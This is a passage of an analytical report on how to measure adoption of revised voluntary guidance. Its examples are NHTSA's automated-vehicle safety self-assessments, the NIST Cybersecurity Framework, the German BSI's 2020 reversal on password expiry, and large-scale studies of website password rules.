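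NHTSA's 2025 request to renew the collection therefore cut the forecast from 20 to 4. In theory, the 32 of 59 developers that had not yet published could still do so. The agency doubted that all 32 would publish within three years, citing the maturity of the companies and their systems, industry partnerships, and the seven years it had taken for the first 27 to publish. It also assumed that companies that had already published would not update. The government approved the renewal, and the index now shows an expiry date of 30 April 2028.

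NHTSA's figure of 20 a year was a paperwork estimate, and the agency never said that reaching it would count as success. But it had expected developers to keep their VSSAs current, and most seem to have published one without updating it.

In the 2021 statement, NHTSA also concluded that developers were not documenting any more than before, because industry standards and good engineering already called for most of what ADS 2.0 recommended. This conclusion matters more to the question of practice than the falling forecast does. In 2017 NHTSA had allowed 1,435 hours a year for each developer: 600 to write the VSSA, and 835 for the extra analysis and documentation that following the guidance might require. In 2021 it cut the 835 hours to zero.

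So NHTSA, which issued the guidance, believed it had led companies to describe their safety records in public but not to keep more of them. NHTSA doesn't mention a survey or an audit behind this conclusion, so it is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, and it concerns documents rather than how the vehicles drive. The conclusion still has some credibility because NHTSA had the most reason to believe the guidance worked.

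### What the documents contain

Most VSSAs are illustrated reports that go through the 12 safety elements. The first three ran to 43 pages (Waymo), 44 (Ford) and 33 (General Motors). NHTSA supplied a template but did not require it, and some companies put their safety information on a general web page instead.

Williams acknowledged that the level of detail varies a great deal. Williams's slides quote four unnamed companies on what their vehicles do when something fails. One describes a "fallback stop", in which the vehicle switches on its hazard lights, sounds the horn, holds the steering where it was and slows at a constant rate. An engineer could test that on a track. Another company wrote that its vehicle would slow down or pull over "as appropriate", which almost any behaviour would satisfy. Both companies have addressed the element, so they count equally.

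Even specific statements may describe work the company was already doing. Ford reported putting two trained people in every test vehicle, and General Motors reported a similar arrangement. These are real safeguards, but neither statement shows that the company adopted them because of ADS 2.0.

Traffic Technology Today compared the first three VSSAs and found the companies taking a similar approach, each testing a Level 4 vehicle inside a mapped area of a city. The Eno Center, a transport think tank, thought VSSAs had generally become more informative over time and that BMW's was among the most thorough. Both are useful comparisons by people who know the field, but neither scores every document against all 12 elements.

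Such a score would not be very hard to produce, since 26 documents and 12 elements make 312 passages to read. Two readers could independently mark each one as missing, a general assurance, or a claim specific enough for an outsider to check, then compare their marks. Repeating this on archived copies would show whether the Eno Center's impression of improvement holds across the set or mainly reflects a few good documents.

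NHTSA has not done this, because it neither reviews nor approves VSSAs. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, written for the 2025 renewal, staff read new documents for awareness and spend less than an hour on each. The agency estimated the cost to the government at $256.24 a year, which covers four hours of one analyst's time. It also uses VSSAs as a starting point for research meetings with developers.

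### Critics and defenders

Consumer Watchdog objected to both the number of VSSAs and their quality. Its technology director, John Simpson, said the first one read "more like a marketing brochure" than a detailed safety assessment. When there were three, he told Laing that a working programme would have produced 55, one for every company with a California permit.

The complaint that there were too few documents has held up less well than the complaint about their quality. By the end of 2020, the number of documents equaled nearly half the number of permit holders, which is respectable for a request with no penalty attached. But if the documents are essentially promotional, even 55 of them would not have helped much.

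The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, reached a similar view after investigating the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* concludes that the self-assessments have "a very limited benefit" and that many lack meaningful safety or technical information, because they are voluntary and NHTSA does not evaluate them. The board recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment before road testing and evaluate each one for appropriate safeguards.

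Making VSSAs compulsory would bring the adoption rate close to 100% but could leave every document as vague as before. Evaluating them would give companies a reason to improve the content. Uber was not among the three companies that had published a VSSA by September 2018, so it had none at the time of the crash, though it did by June 2019. A rule that required only publication would have made Uber write one earlier, but would not have guaranteed that anybody examined its safeguards.

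The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, was more supportive in its comments on the renewal. Its researchers welcomed the continued request for VSSAs but pointed out that companies are not asked how they will collect and share the information outsiders need to check their safety claims. They wanted each VSSA to state where the company would publish data on its crashes and on how much its vehicles drive.

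NHTSA replied that it could not change what a VSSA contains without revising ADS 2.0, and that no revision was under way. It responded to the NTSB's proposals by saying that the guidance was voluntary and that VSSAs were not subject to federal approval. These replies were procedurally correct, since the agency was only renewing an existing request, but they did not address the criticism of the documents.

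Defenders of the voluntary approach have mostly based their case on the state of the technology. Heidi King, then NHTSA's deputy administrator, said in 2018 that voluntary disclosure was appropriate because nobody had yet demonstrated a need to regulate. NHTSA adds that companies can explain their approach without revealing trade secrets, and that small firms can write a disclosure that suits their resources. The companies that had not published a disclosure in 2018 mainly cited timing. Toyota said it would keep exploring the idea, while Honda said it had no plans to publish in the near future.

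State governments offer the best evidence that the documents have some use. California's motor-vehicle department and highway patrol supported keeping the VSSA in 2021, and NHTSA reports that some states read VSSAs before issuing test permits. This gives developers in those states a practical reason to publish one and perhaps to be specific. Public interest is harder to judge. The index received 33,832 page views from January 2018 to late December 2020, about 31 a day, but an unknown share must have come from the industry.

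On balance, the critics have the stronger argument about content. The defenders are right that the VSSA was meant to inform the public, not to certify safety, but a document meant to inform should contain claims that readers can check. NHTSA has not systematically examined how many VSSAs contain such claims.

### AV STEP, a more demanding alternative

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme that would have partly met these criticisms. The *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, or AV STEP, would have been a national framework for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles. Participants would have had to report to NHTSA, disclose information publicly and deal with independent assessors. In return, they could have received exemptions from federal vehicle standards. These exemptions matter a great deal to a company whose vehicle has no steering wheel.

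NHTSA withdrew the AV STEP proposal in late June 2026, so the program never started. It had reconsidered the proposal in light of the comments and progress on its other initiatives. The Congressional Research Service's report, updated in July, still says NHTSA is analysing comments on the proposal.

The main reason was that NHTSA expected low adoption. It had wanted the programme to cover a substantial volume of automated driving, but the comments persuaded it to expect "sparse participation", according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, warned that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefit for most potential applicants. The ACES Mobility Coalition, another industry group, saw no meaningful safety benefit. The National Safety Council wanted the programme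 to be mandatory. Commenters also had doubts about the independent assessors and disagreed over how the programme should fit with state rules.

These groups had an interest in the outcome. A trade association that dislikes a reporting requirement will predict low participation whether or not its members would stay away, and the exemptions might have attracted more members than it admitted. NHTSA had meanwhile made exemptions easier to obtain by other routes, which weakened the main reason to join. *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable, reports that the agency considered its 2025 framework and expanded exemption programme better suited to its aims.

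This episode shows why adoption rates are a poor way to rank voluntary programmes. About half of developers were willing to publish a VSSA, which they wrote in their own words and nobody would assess. NHTSA expected far fewer to join AV STEP, which would have required outside assessment and continuing reports. If AV STEP had opened with six participants, its adoption rate would have been much lower than the VSSA's, but the public might have learned more from those six.

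NHTSA is now revising ADS 2.0, which will make counting harder. The index doesn't give a document's date or the version of the guidance it follows, so once new guidance exists, an evaluator could easily mistake a 2019 VSSA for adoption of it. NHTSA also plans to publish draft chapters one at a time and combine them later, so a developer may announce that it follows one chapter before there is a complete version to adopt. Before new guidance comes out, an evaluator should save a dated copy of every VSSA and decide whether following a draft chapter will count as adoption.

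### Who uses which NIST Cybersecurity Framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is in principle a better test of whether people move from one version to the next, because it has had three: 1.0 in 2014, 1.1 in 2018 and 2.0 in 2024. The framework is a catalogue of security outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of devices. An organisation uses it to write a "profile" comparing its current security with the security it wants. Version 1.1 expanded the advice on suppliers. Version 2.0 added a group of outcomes called "govern" and was written for organisations of every kind, whereas the earlier versions were chiefly for critical infrastructure such as power and water.

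Organisations do not have to register to use the framework, and NIST does not certify or list users, so estimates of uptake depend on asking people. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of US organisations used the framework in 2015 and predicted 50% by 2020. A 2016 survey of just over 300 American IT and security professionals, conducted for the security company Tenable, also found a share of about three in ten.

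Both estimates must refer to version 1.0, since no other version existed at the time. The Tenable sample probably leans towards organisations that take security seriously, because a firm with no security staff has nobody to answer such a survey. Respondents also decided for themselves what "using" the framework meant. Gartner's 50% was a prediction, so it is not evidence that half of organisations ever adopted the framework.

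The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed adoption in the 16 sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure. In 2018 it found that none of the sectors' lead federal agencies had measured how many organisations used the framework. In 2020 most still had no method for doing so. By 2022 the lead agencies for three sectors had determined the extent of adoption, those for four more had taken first steps, and nine sectors remained unmeasured.

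For its 2020 report, GAO also interviewed 12 organisations across six sectors, and all 12 used the framework at least in part. Their accounts can help explain how organisations use the framework and what they gain from it, but cannot show what share of organisations have adopted it, because GAO did not choose the 12 at random and included no non-users.

GAO's tally of sectors covers the framework as a whole, so it does not show how many organisations had moved from version 1.0 to 1.1. All three reports also came out before version 2.0. They are good evidence that the government could not say how widely organisations had adopted its best-known voluntary security guidance eight years after publishing it, but they provide almost no evidence about the effect of a revision.

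Federal agencies should be counted separately because a 2017 executive order told them to use the framework "or any successor document", so each new version applies to them automatically. Including them in a survey of private companies would inflate the voluntary adoption rate and make the switch to a new version look faster than it was.

Many respondents will not know which version their organisation uses, and some will name the latest because it sounds right. A better survey could also ask for the date of the organisation's current profile and whether that profile has a section headed "govern". The heading is new in version 2.0, although some of the outcomes under it come from version 1.1, so its presence would show that someone had reorganised the profile around the new text. To find out whether the organisation had also changed its security, the survey would have to ask which outcomes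 it added and when it began working on them.

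## Measuring practice before and after a revision

Measuring whether developers changed their practice requires a record of what they did before, which issuers of guidance rarely collect. Such a record exists for Germany's password advice because researchers surveyed companies about their password rules in the autumn of 2019, a few months before the BSI reversed part of that advice. The researchers then asked German companies the same question in 2020, 2022 and 2023. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) reports the results, which are probably the clearest direct test of whether a revision of voluntary guidance changed practice.

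### What the BSI changed in 2020

Password expiry rules make employees choose a new password on a schedule, often every 90 days. They were meant to make a leaked password out of date before an attacker got hold of it, and to leave attackers too little time to guess one. By 2020, researchers had been arguing against expiry for about a decade. It annoys people, and many respond by slightly altering the old password or reusing one from another account.

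In the 2019 edition of the IT-Grundschutz compendium, the BSI wrote that passwords "SHOULD be changed at appropriate intervals". In the 2020 edition, it asked organisations to prompt for a new password only when they had a valid reason, and wrote that changes based on time alone "SHOULD be avoided". It also told them to take measures to detect compromised passwords, for example by watching for simultaneous logins from different places. These measures could take companies much more effort than the regular password changes had.

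BSI's *Umsetzungshinweise zum Baustein ORP.4* (2020), implementation hints for the compendium's module on identities and access rights, makes an exception for organisations that have no adequate way to detect compromised passwords. The BSI suggested that they consider whether to accept the drawbacks of scheduled password changes, for instance every six months. A company that still required scheduled changes in 2023 was therefore not necessarily ignoring the new advice. However, the hints are only an aid. The BSI publishes them separately from the compendium, and it allowed organisations to keep using the 2019 set.

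A certificate based on IT-Grundschutz lasts three years, with an audit every year, so Gerlitz and colleagues reasoned that changes to the compendium should reach industry within three years. They ran their last survey in January 2023, almost exactly at the end of that period.

### The four surveys

In each round, the researchers used the BSI's newsletter to invite people responsible for authentication at their companies. The first round also used other channels, and Gerlitz, Häring and Smith (2021) analysed 83 companies from it in *Please do not use !?_ or your License Plate Number*. For the comparison over time, the team kept only newsletter respondents whose companies had a central account for each employee, which left 54 from 2019.

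The main question was open-ended. It asked what rules passwords had to meet, gave a change "after x days" as one example, and encouraged respondents to paste in their policy. The researchers mixed the 2020 and 2022 answers before coding them, so that the coders did not know which year they were reading. This is a sensible precaution when coders expect a fall.

| Survey | Companies | Expiry | Explicitly no expiry | Policy given, expiry not mentioned | No policy given |
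|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept–Oct 2019 | 54 | 39 (72%) | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Oct–Nov 2020 | 52 | 27 (52%) | 5 | 18 | 2 |
| Feb–Mar 2022 | 63 | 22 (35%) | 13 | 25 | 3 |
| Jan 2023 | 80 | 28 (35%) | 18 | 26 | 8 |

The share of companies reporting password expiry was 20 percentage points lower about eight months after the revision, and another 17 points lower by early 2022. The decline then seems to have stopped, although the samples were small enough to miss a real change of 15 points between the last two surveys. The share requiring a change every 90 days fell from a third in 2019 to 6% in 2023. No company in 2023 reported the most common policy from 2019, which required passwords of at least eight characters of three kinds, changed every 90 days.

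### Working out the odds ratio

The researchers' main test compares 2019 with 2023. In one version, they counted a policy that did not mention expiry as a policy without it. This gave 39 companies with expiry and 13 without in 2019, and 28 with and 44 without in 2023. The odds of expiry in a given year are the number of companies with it divided by the number without it:

2019: 39 ÷ 13 = 3.00

2023: 28 ÷ 44 = 0.636

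Odds ratio: 3.00 ÷ 0.636 = 4.71

Among companies that described a policy, the share using expiry fell from 75% in 2019 to 39% in 2023. Expiry was about twice as common in 2019, but the odds that a company used it were almost five times as high. Readers often confuse these two comparisons, and for a practice that most companies follow, the odds ratio always makes the difference look larger.

A Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, gave a p-value that rounds to 0.00. The fall is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is much less certain. Because the comparison covers only 124 companies, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, roughly 2 to 10 by a standard approximation.

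The stricter version leaves out every company that did not mention expiry. That leaves 39 with and one without in 2019, and 28 with and 18 without in 2023:

(39 ÷ 1) ÷ (28 ÷ 18) = 25.07

The ratio of 25.07 depends heavily on the one company that said in 2019 that it had no expiry. If two companies had said so, the ratio would have been about 12.5. The stricter test helps check that the fall does not come from how the researchers treated silence, but its ratio is a poor estimate of the size of the fall.

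The truth probably lies between the two versions. In 2023 the researchers also asked about expiry directly, and 73% of the companies that had not mentioned it did not report using it. They could not check this for 2019. Since 39 of the 40 companies that mentioned expiry in 2019 were using it, companies that did not mention it may well have been more likely to use it then than in 2023, in which case the 4.71 understates the change.

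### Two figures for 2023

That direct question is also why the paper has two figures for 2023. In the open question, 28 of 80 companies (35%) reported password expiry. The direct question, which came after a page break, was whether the company technically forced employees to change their passwords. It raised the total to 36 companies (45%), because eight respondents had not thought to mention expiry in the open question.

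The 45% figure is the better estimate of how common expiry was in 2023, but it should not be compared with the 2019 figure, because the 2019 survey asked only the open question. Gerlitz and colleagues therefore used the 35% from the open question in their statistical tests, although in their conclusion they describe a fall from 72.2% to 45%, which mixes the two questions. On the open question alone, the share fell from 72% to 35%, or 37 points instead of 27.

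The 2019 figure can also be adjusted. If silent companies in 2019 had concealed expiry at the same rate as in 2023, about three of the 12 would have been using it. The 2019 figure would then be 42 of 54, or 78%, and the fall to 45% would be 33 points. Both comparisons are possible only because researchers kept the open question in 2023 when they added the better one.

### Companies that kept expiry did not clearly relax it

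The researchers also expected companies that kept expiry to allow more time between changes. One respondent reported doing so: "We went from 90 days to 1 year." But the difference in intervals between the 38 companies that gave one in 2019 and the 27 that did in 2023 was not statistically significant (p = 0.131).

This null result is hard to interpret. The groups are small, and companies that abolished password expiry after 2019 are missing from the 2023 group. If companies with long intervals were the most willing to abolish the rule, the remaining companies would look strict even if several had lengthened their intervals. Ten of the 27 still required a new password more often than every 180 days. The other 17 had intervals of at least six months, the interval the BSI had mentioned as a fallback.

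### Why companies kept it

In 2023, 36 respondents explained why their companies still used password expiry. The most common reason, given by 17, was that it improved security. About half of these answers were vague, such as that it "gives some security", but others were more specific. One respondent feared that after a year an employee would probably have used the same password on another service that had since been hacked. Another used expiry to get rid of passwords stored with outdated scrambling methods, and a third had a system that could not accept passwords longer than eight characters.

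The worry about reused passwords has some basis, since a scheduled change does stop an attacker who tries exactly the password that leaked. Gerlitz and colleagues reply that attackers can also try variations of it, and they cite a study by the security company Agari in which half of stolen logins were used within twelve hours. Even monthly changes would come too late for most of those logins.

Twelve respondents said they were still required to enforce expiry. Five cited requirements from outside institutions, including the payment-card industry's security standard and official rules for classified data, and three cited customers or their contracts. The other four cited internal company rules, which in one case went against the advice of the company's own IT security department. Five more respondents attributed expiry to inertia, and four had no alternative in place. One respondent said their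 company was trying to drop the rule but still had to convince the auditor.

Better publicity would not have solved most of these problems, although some companies did lack information. Eight months after the revision, 25% of respondents did not know about it, even though they had come to the survey through the BSI's own newsletter. In addition, 23% of respondents in 2023 still considered regular password changes best practice. Some said they kept password expiry because the BSI recommended it or because it was wrong not to change passwords regularly.

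Companies also had trouble with the BSI's newly added request to detect compromised passwords. Of 66 respondents who answered a question about this, 36 had technical checks and 25 did not. Those without checks mentioned a lack of suitable technology, money, time or staff, and one reported a conflict with the works council, which represents employees. The BSI offered only hints, which Gerlitz and colleagues call very vague. It suggested looking through log files for unusual access and noted that special security products existed.

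A table in the paper compares expiry with technical checks, which helps identify the companies that were out of line with the new advice. Of the 33 companies with expiry, 20 had no such checks, so they could plausibly appeal to the BSI's exception. Only the other 13, which had checks and still forced scheduled changes, clearly departed from the revised advice. The 45% figure is therefore weaker evidence that companies were defying the advice.

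Another table shows that lack of opportunity wasn't the whole explanation for companies keeping password expiry. Of ten companies that had last changed their password policy before the BSI reversed its advice, nine made passwords expire. Of 34 that had changed it since, 19 had left the rule in. The difference between the two groups was not significant once the researchers corrected for testing several factors, and neither company size nor running critical infrastructure made a significant difference.

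Angela Sasse, who studies the human side of security, gives a blunter explanation for slow adoption in Ruhr University Bochum's *Why the Change Your Password Day is outdated from a research perspective*. Early results from her department suggest that most companies follow the motto "If it ain't broke, don't fix it" and invest in something new only after an incident or when customers start to leave. Password expiry rules fit this pattern because they can annoy employees for years without causing a visible failure.

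### How much of the fall the BSI can claim

The fall in expiry is well established for the companies surveyed, but it is less certain that the BSI caused it.

The four surveys sampled different groups of companies, so some of the change could come from who replied. Only two respondents in 2022 said they had taken part the previous time. The clearest difference between the groups is in company size, with companies of at least 1,000 employees falling from 46% of the sample in 2019 to 29% in 2023. This probably had little effect on the result, because large and small companies in the 2023 sample used expiry at similar rates, but the groups could also have differed in ways nobody measured.

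The survey also recruited all its respondents through the newsletter of the body whose influence was in question. They were unusually likely to hear about the revision and perhaps more willing to act on it, so the fall may well have been smaller among German companies in general. The researchers point out that it could also have been larger, because people who care a lot about security may keep every measure that seems to help. Because the survey recruited through the same channel each year, the trend is more reliable than the figures for any single year.

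The data are also self-reported. Policy text that a respondent pastes in is better evidence than a policy recalled from memory, but it does not prove that the login system enforces the rule. Researchers can read password rules directly from public websites, but a company's internal logins are much harder to inspect.

Finally, the BSI changed its advice later than NIST. NIST had removed its recommendation for regular password changes in a 2016 draft and published the new advice in 2017, and academics had argued for the change even earlier. German companies might therefore have dropped password expiry because of NIST rather than the BSI. The baseline survey suggests that if NIST's advice did influence them, it did so slowly. In autumn 2019, about two years after NIST's final text, 72% of the German companies still reported expiry and only one said it had none. But a single survey before the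 revision cannot show whether expiry was already declining, and an earlier one, from 2017 for example, would have helped a great deal.

Rules about character types are a better test because NIST and the BSI disagreed about them. Many companies require passwords to mix capitals, small letters, digits and symbols. NIST advised against such rules, but the BSI still suggested them in its 2020 hints, for example eight to twelve characters of four kinds. Other German authorities gave similar advice. LSI's *Umgang mit Passwörtern*, a leaflet from Bavaria's state office for IT security, said that the BSI had withdrawn its advice on regular changes and that complexity now mattered much more.

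Both expiry and character rules should have become less common if companies were following NIST, but only expiry if they were following the BSI. Among companies that described a policy, the share with a character rule was 92% in 2020, 90% in 2022 and 85% in 2023. The share with expiry was 75% in 2019, 54% in 2020 and 39% in 2023. By 2023, 18 companies stated that they had no expiry, and only one stated that it had no character rule. These figures fit the BSI's guidance better than NIST's, but this is an inference from figures that Gerlitz and colleagues do not compare in this way.

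This evidence is not decisive, though. Employees hate password expiry, so companies may have been glad to drop it no matter who recommended the change, while rules about which characters a password must contain cause less complaint. Software settings could also have kept one rule in place and not the other.

In the same data, the share of companies requiring at least 12 characters more than doubled, from 19% in 2020 to 44% in 2023, although the BSI's revision set no new minimum length. Its hints included an example of a longer password, with 20 to 25 characters, but still accepted eight. Something besides the revision was evidently changing German password policies during these years, and it may have affected expiry rules as well.

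In the 2020 and 2022 questionnaires, the researchers asked whether the company had adapted its policy because of the BSI's new recommendations, or planned to. The paper does not report the answers. They would be weaker evidence than a comparison group, since people are not always right about why their company did something, but they would be more direct evidence of the recommendations' effect than anything the paper reports.

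### One company that credited the revision

d.vinci, a German supplier of recruitment software, left a public record of its reasons. Its system had prompted users to choose a new password every 90 days, which the company described as following the BSI's recommendations. It then announced that, following the BSI's new recommendations, it would remove the requirement by 6 p.m. on 20 May 2021. This was about 15 months after the revision, between the second and third surveys.

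Unlike the surveys, the announcement suggests whose advice influenced the company. d.vinci knew, and told its users, that NIST had changed its advice in 2017, but it kept the 90-day rule until after the BSI changed its own. This would be expected if the national authority's advice carried more weight than the American one's. But this is only one company, and a firm that wants to drop an unpopular rule has good reason to cite an official source. The 90-day interval was also d.vinci's own interpretation, since the BSI's 2019 compendium had asked only for "appropriate intervals".

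Like d.vinci's own staff, recruiters at its customers stopped getting the prompts, unless they logged in through their employer's system. Many of these recruiters had presumably never heard of the compendium. A survey of those customers might have recorded a change in practice at companies that had not decided to make one.

### Baselines for newer revisions

Research on NIST's password advice has more often measured compliance at a single time. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (2024) checked the online documentation of colleges and universities against four parts of NIST's 2017 revision. It found that scheduled password expiry, character rules and security questions such as "mother's maiden name" were still common, all contrary to the guidelines. Published documentation doesn't depend on anyone's memory, as a survey does, but checking it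 once can't show whether practice changed. Expiry could be common because universities ignored NIST, or because nearly all of them had once required it and half had since stopped.

NIST has made its advice stricter. In 2017 it wrote that organisations SHOULD NOT require periodic password changes. It now says they "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", wording that heise online's *Change Your Password Day* (2026) quotes beside the BSI's unchanged clause. An organisation that still uses expiry can therefore no longer claim to conform to NIST's guidance.

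The 2024 university study could supply the baseline if researchers repeated it at the same institutions using the same method. Tracking each institution would also avoid the main weakness of the German surveys, where the respondents changed every time. However, according to NIST (2025), the final text of July 2025 followed almost four years of work, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. Universities that read the drafts could have changed their rules before the official date, and a study that used early 2025 as its "before" would treat those changed rules as unaffected by the revision.

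## Finding out what happens to superseded versions

After an issuer replaces guidance, developers can drop the old version or keep using it, knowingly or not. Some apply the new advice to new customers and leave existing accounts or products unchanged. Others keep the old version because a contract, an audit checklist or another standard still cites it. Many developers have probably never made a decision, because a supplier built the old advice into software they installed years ago.

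Researchers can most easily tell whether developers have dropped the old version when the revision reversed a rule. For example, the stricter level of NIST's 2004 guideline included rules about the types of characters in a password, and the 2017 text advised against such rules.

If developers kept the old version for existing users, older and newer products will differ, so the evaluator has to inspect accounts opened, or vehicles sold, both before and after the revision.

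To find cross-references to a superseded version, the evaluator searches contracts, checklists and standards for its number or date, then checks when developers changed their practice. If they changed it when the citing document changed, but not when the issuer revised the guidance, they were probably following the citing document.

For software, the evaluator finds out which products developers use and what default settings those products have. If many unrelated developers share both a supplier and an unusual setting, they probably never chose the setting.

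### Testing passwords on 20,119 websites

The largest body of evidence on old guidance comes from Alroomi and Li's *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (2023). Only a quarter of the 200 websites they sampled described their password rules, so they wrote a program that works out the rules by trying to open accounts.

The program first looks for any password the site will accept. It starts with six characters and works upwards, using passwords that mix capitals, lowercase letters, digits and symbols and contain no words or sequences, so that almost any set of rules would allow one of them. It then changes one feature at a time. For example, if a site accepts "Mx7-cS4@", the program next tries "MX7-CS4@", which has no lowercase letters. A rejection means the site requires them.

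The program finds the shortest and longest passwords allowed by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. It also tests whether the site accepts spaces, emoji, common words and a well-known leaked password. Finally, it submits a password that should fail, and if the site accepts it, the researchers know something has gone wrong. A single site could receive up to 105 attempts, at most one every half hour, and end up with 37 unused accounts.

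Alroomi and Li ran the program in December 2021 on a list of the million most popular web domains. It found sign-up pages on about 141,000 and completed its tests on about 26,000. Discarding implausible results left 20,119 sites. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and confirmed the program's findings. Sites with long forms, fees or email checks before registration mostly dropped out, so the sample over-represents simple sites. However, the researchers also examined some of the excluded sites by hand and found similar patterns.

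Alroomi and Li then compared each site's rules with nine sets of guidance, some of which have several levels. The table gives the results for NIST and the two recent BSI editions, with the tests they derived from each text.

| Guidance | What a site had to do to count | Sites that did |
|---|---|---|
| NIST 1985, low level | Require at least 4 characters and a digit | 16.7% |
| NIST 2004, level 1 | Require at least 6 characters; allow special characters | 42.1% |
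| NIST 2004, level 2 | Require at least 8 characters and a mix of types; block common passwords; allow special characters | 5.5% |
| NIST 2017, recommended | Allow at least 64 characters, spaces, all ordinary symbols and emoji; have no rules on character types | 30.8% |
| NIST 2017, mandatory | Require at least 8 characters; block leaked passwords, dictionary words, repeats and sequences | 1.8% |
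| BSI 2019 | Require at least 8 characters of two types | 14.6% |
| BSI 2020 | The same, and block common passwords | 5.9% |

### Meeting a rule without following it

More sites met NIST's basic 2004 advice than either part of its 2017 advice, which Alroomi and Li take as a sign of the "staying power of recommendations". A web summary of the paper, Georgia Tech's *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*, describes many websites as still following outdated guidelines. But in the paper, Alroomi and Li acknowledge that they could not tell whether site owners had chosen to follow any of these guidelines.

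The basic 2004 level is very easy to meet. A site that requires six characters and allows symbols will pass, even if its owner has never heard of NIST. Only 5.5% of sites met the stricter level in the same document, almost 37 points fewer than met the basic level. That difference is about three times the gap between the basic 2004 level and the recommended 2017 level, so how strict the guidance is seems to matter a good deal more than when NIST published it.

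The groups also overlap. A site that accepts any password of six or more characters, with no other restrictions, meets both the basic 2004 level and the recommended 2017 level. It fails the mandatory 2017 level because six characters are too few. Alroomi and Li list the 15 most common complete sets of rules, and one can calculate from that list that at least 14.8% of all sites met both the 2004 and the 2017 tests, so nobody could tell which version, if any, those sites were following.

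The 30.8% is no better as a measure of modern practice. NIST put its minimum length in the mandatory part of the 2017 text, so the recommended part alone has none. The most common set of rules in the study, found on 8.3% of sites, accepted any password, even a single letter, and those sites count as meeting NIST's 2017 recommendations. Together with the other sites on the list that had minimums below eight and no further restrictions, they make up 20.2% of sites, or about two-thirds of the 30.8%.

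At the other end, 1.8% may be too low. NIST's 2017 text requires websites to check new passwords against a blocklist, but it gives dictionary words and repeated or sequential characters only as examples of what the list may contain. Alroomi and Li counted only sites that rejected all of these.

The 1985 figure of 16.7% mostly measures how common digit rules are, because about 18% of the sites required a digit and almost all of those would also have required four characters. Some site owners may have taken their rule from a chain of documents that began in 1985, but many must have copied another website or thought of it themselves.

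The BSI's 2020 edition could not have scored higher than its 2019 edition. As the researchers coded them, the 2020 text contains everything in the 2019 text plus one extra requirement, so any site that met the later edition also met the earlier one. The same problem will arise whenever a revision only tightens guidance, because every site that meets the new version will also count towards the old version's score.

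A better test would revisit the same sites and count how many had switched from rules that fit only the 2004 guidance to rules that fit the 2017 guidance. Alroomi and Li cite an earlier study that checked 69 websites in 2007 and again in 2009 and found that 45% had changed their password rules, which suggests that some website owners do revisit these settings.

### Settings that came with the software

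The most common minimum password length in Alroomi and Li's study was five characters, which 38% of the sites used. None of the guidance they examined recommends five. They manually checked 500 of the sites with a five-character minimum and found that 85% ran on Shopify, a platform for online shops. Shopify's customer support confirmed that five was the platform's default.

If the 500 sites are typical, Shopify shops made up about 32% of the whole sample (0.85 × 38%). Nearly all of them missed the basic 2004 level by one character. If Shopify had required six characters instead of five, the share of sites meeting NIST's 2004 advice could have been as high as 74% instead of 42.1%, even if no shop owner had read the advice. Because one supplier could change the figure this much, it is poor evidence of what thousands of website owners think of NIST.

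Some of the weakest rules also came from software. Of 475 sites that accepted single-character passwords, 19% used WooCommerce, another shop system, which had no minimum length by default. Most of the others had custom code that only checked that the password box wasn't empty.

These defaults show how an old version of NIST's guidance could survive, although they are not old versions themselves. If a supplier had set its default to six characters in 2005 and never changed it, thousands of sites would still be meeting the 2004 text today. An evaluator can check whether sites chose a setting or inherited it by grouping them by platform and counting how many depart from the default. The supplier's release notes should show when it last changed the setting, and perhaps why.

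Interviews provide some evidence of administrators' reasoning. *Investigating the Password Policy Practices of Website Administrators*, by Sahin, Al Roomi and colleagues, reports interviews with 11 people who had managed password rules for US websites. Three had taken some of their rules from software defaults. Two interviewees said they would have checked for certain kinds of weak password if their software had offered it by default.

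Seven of the 11 still made passwords expire, and one explained that the site's system followed an older version of NIST's guidelines. The sign-up tests can't provide such direct evidence. The same administrator knew that the site was behind NIST's current advice and wanted to drop expiry, but said that departing from management's request would require going through an exception process. A sample of 11 volunteers can't show how common such cases are, and the researchers warn against reading the counts that way.

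### Auditors and other people's standards

The most popular websites appear more likely than others to keep old password rules, which suggests that neglect isn't the main reason the rules survive, since the largest companies have security staff to keep up with research. In *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices*, Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan (2022) examined 120 of the most popular websites and found that 45% still required particular types of character. Alroomi and Li found such rules on only about 15% of their much broader sample. The studies used different methods, but within Alroomi and Li's data, 29% of sites in the top 10,000 required a digit, compared with 18% overall.

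Large companies therefore seem to keep character rules for some reason other than neglect. Princeton's *Call to research*, a page about the 120-site study, offers four hypotheses. Websites may have to pass security audits by firms, such as Deloitte, that recommend or require outdated practices. The rules may exist to make the sites look secure to users. Companies may have shifted their attention to additional login checks, such as codes sent by phone. Or they may face some practical constraint that researchers don't know about.

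The audit hypothesis is plausible because large companies undergo more audits than small ones, but Lee and colleagues did not test it. Only scattered accounts support it, such as the respondent in the German survey who still had to convince an auditor before dropping password expiry. An administrator in the US interviews said auditors reported that the site blocked reuse of only the last four passwords when the requirement was five, and the director had the staff correct it.

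That account shows that an auditor can get a password rule changed quickly, but not that auditors enforce superseded rules. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to collect the checklists that audit firms use, note which edition of each standard the checklists cite, and see whether audited companies change their rules soon after a checklist changes.

A rule that looks outdated sometimes comes from another organization's current standard. Van Driel's 2025 thesis at the Dutch Open University, *"12345", wherefore art thou accepted?*, compared the password rules of Dutch public bodies with several standards. All the municipalities surveyed and 85% of the universities fell short of NIST's standard but met BIO 1.0, the Dutch government's security baseline.

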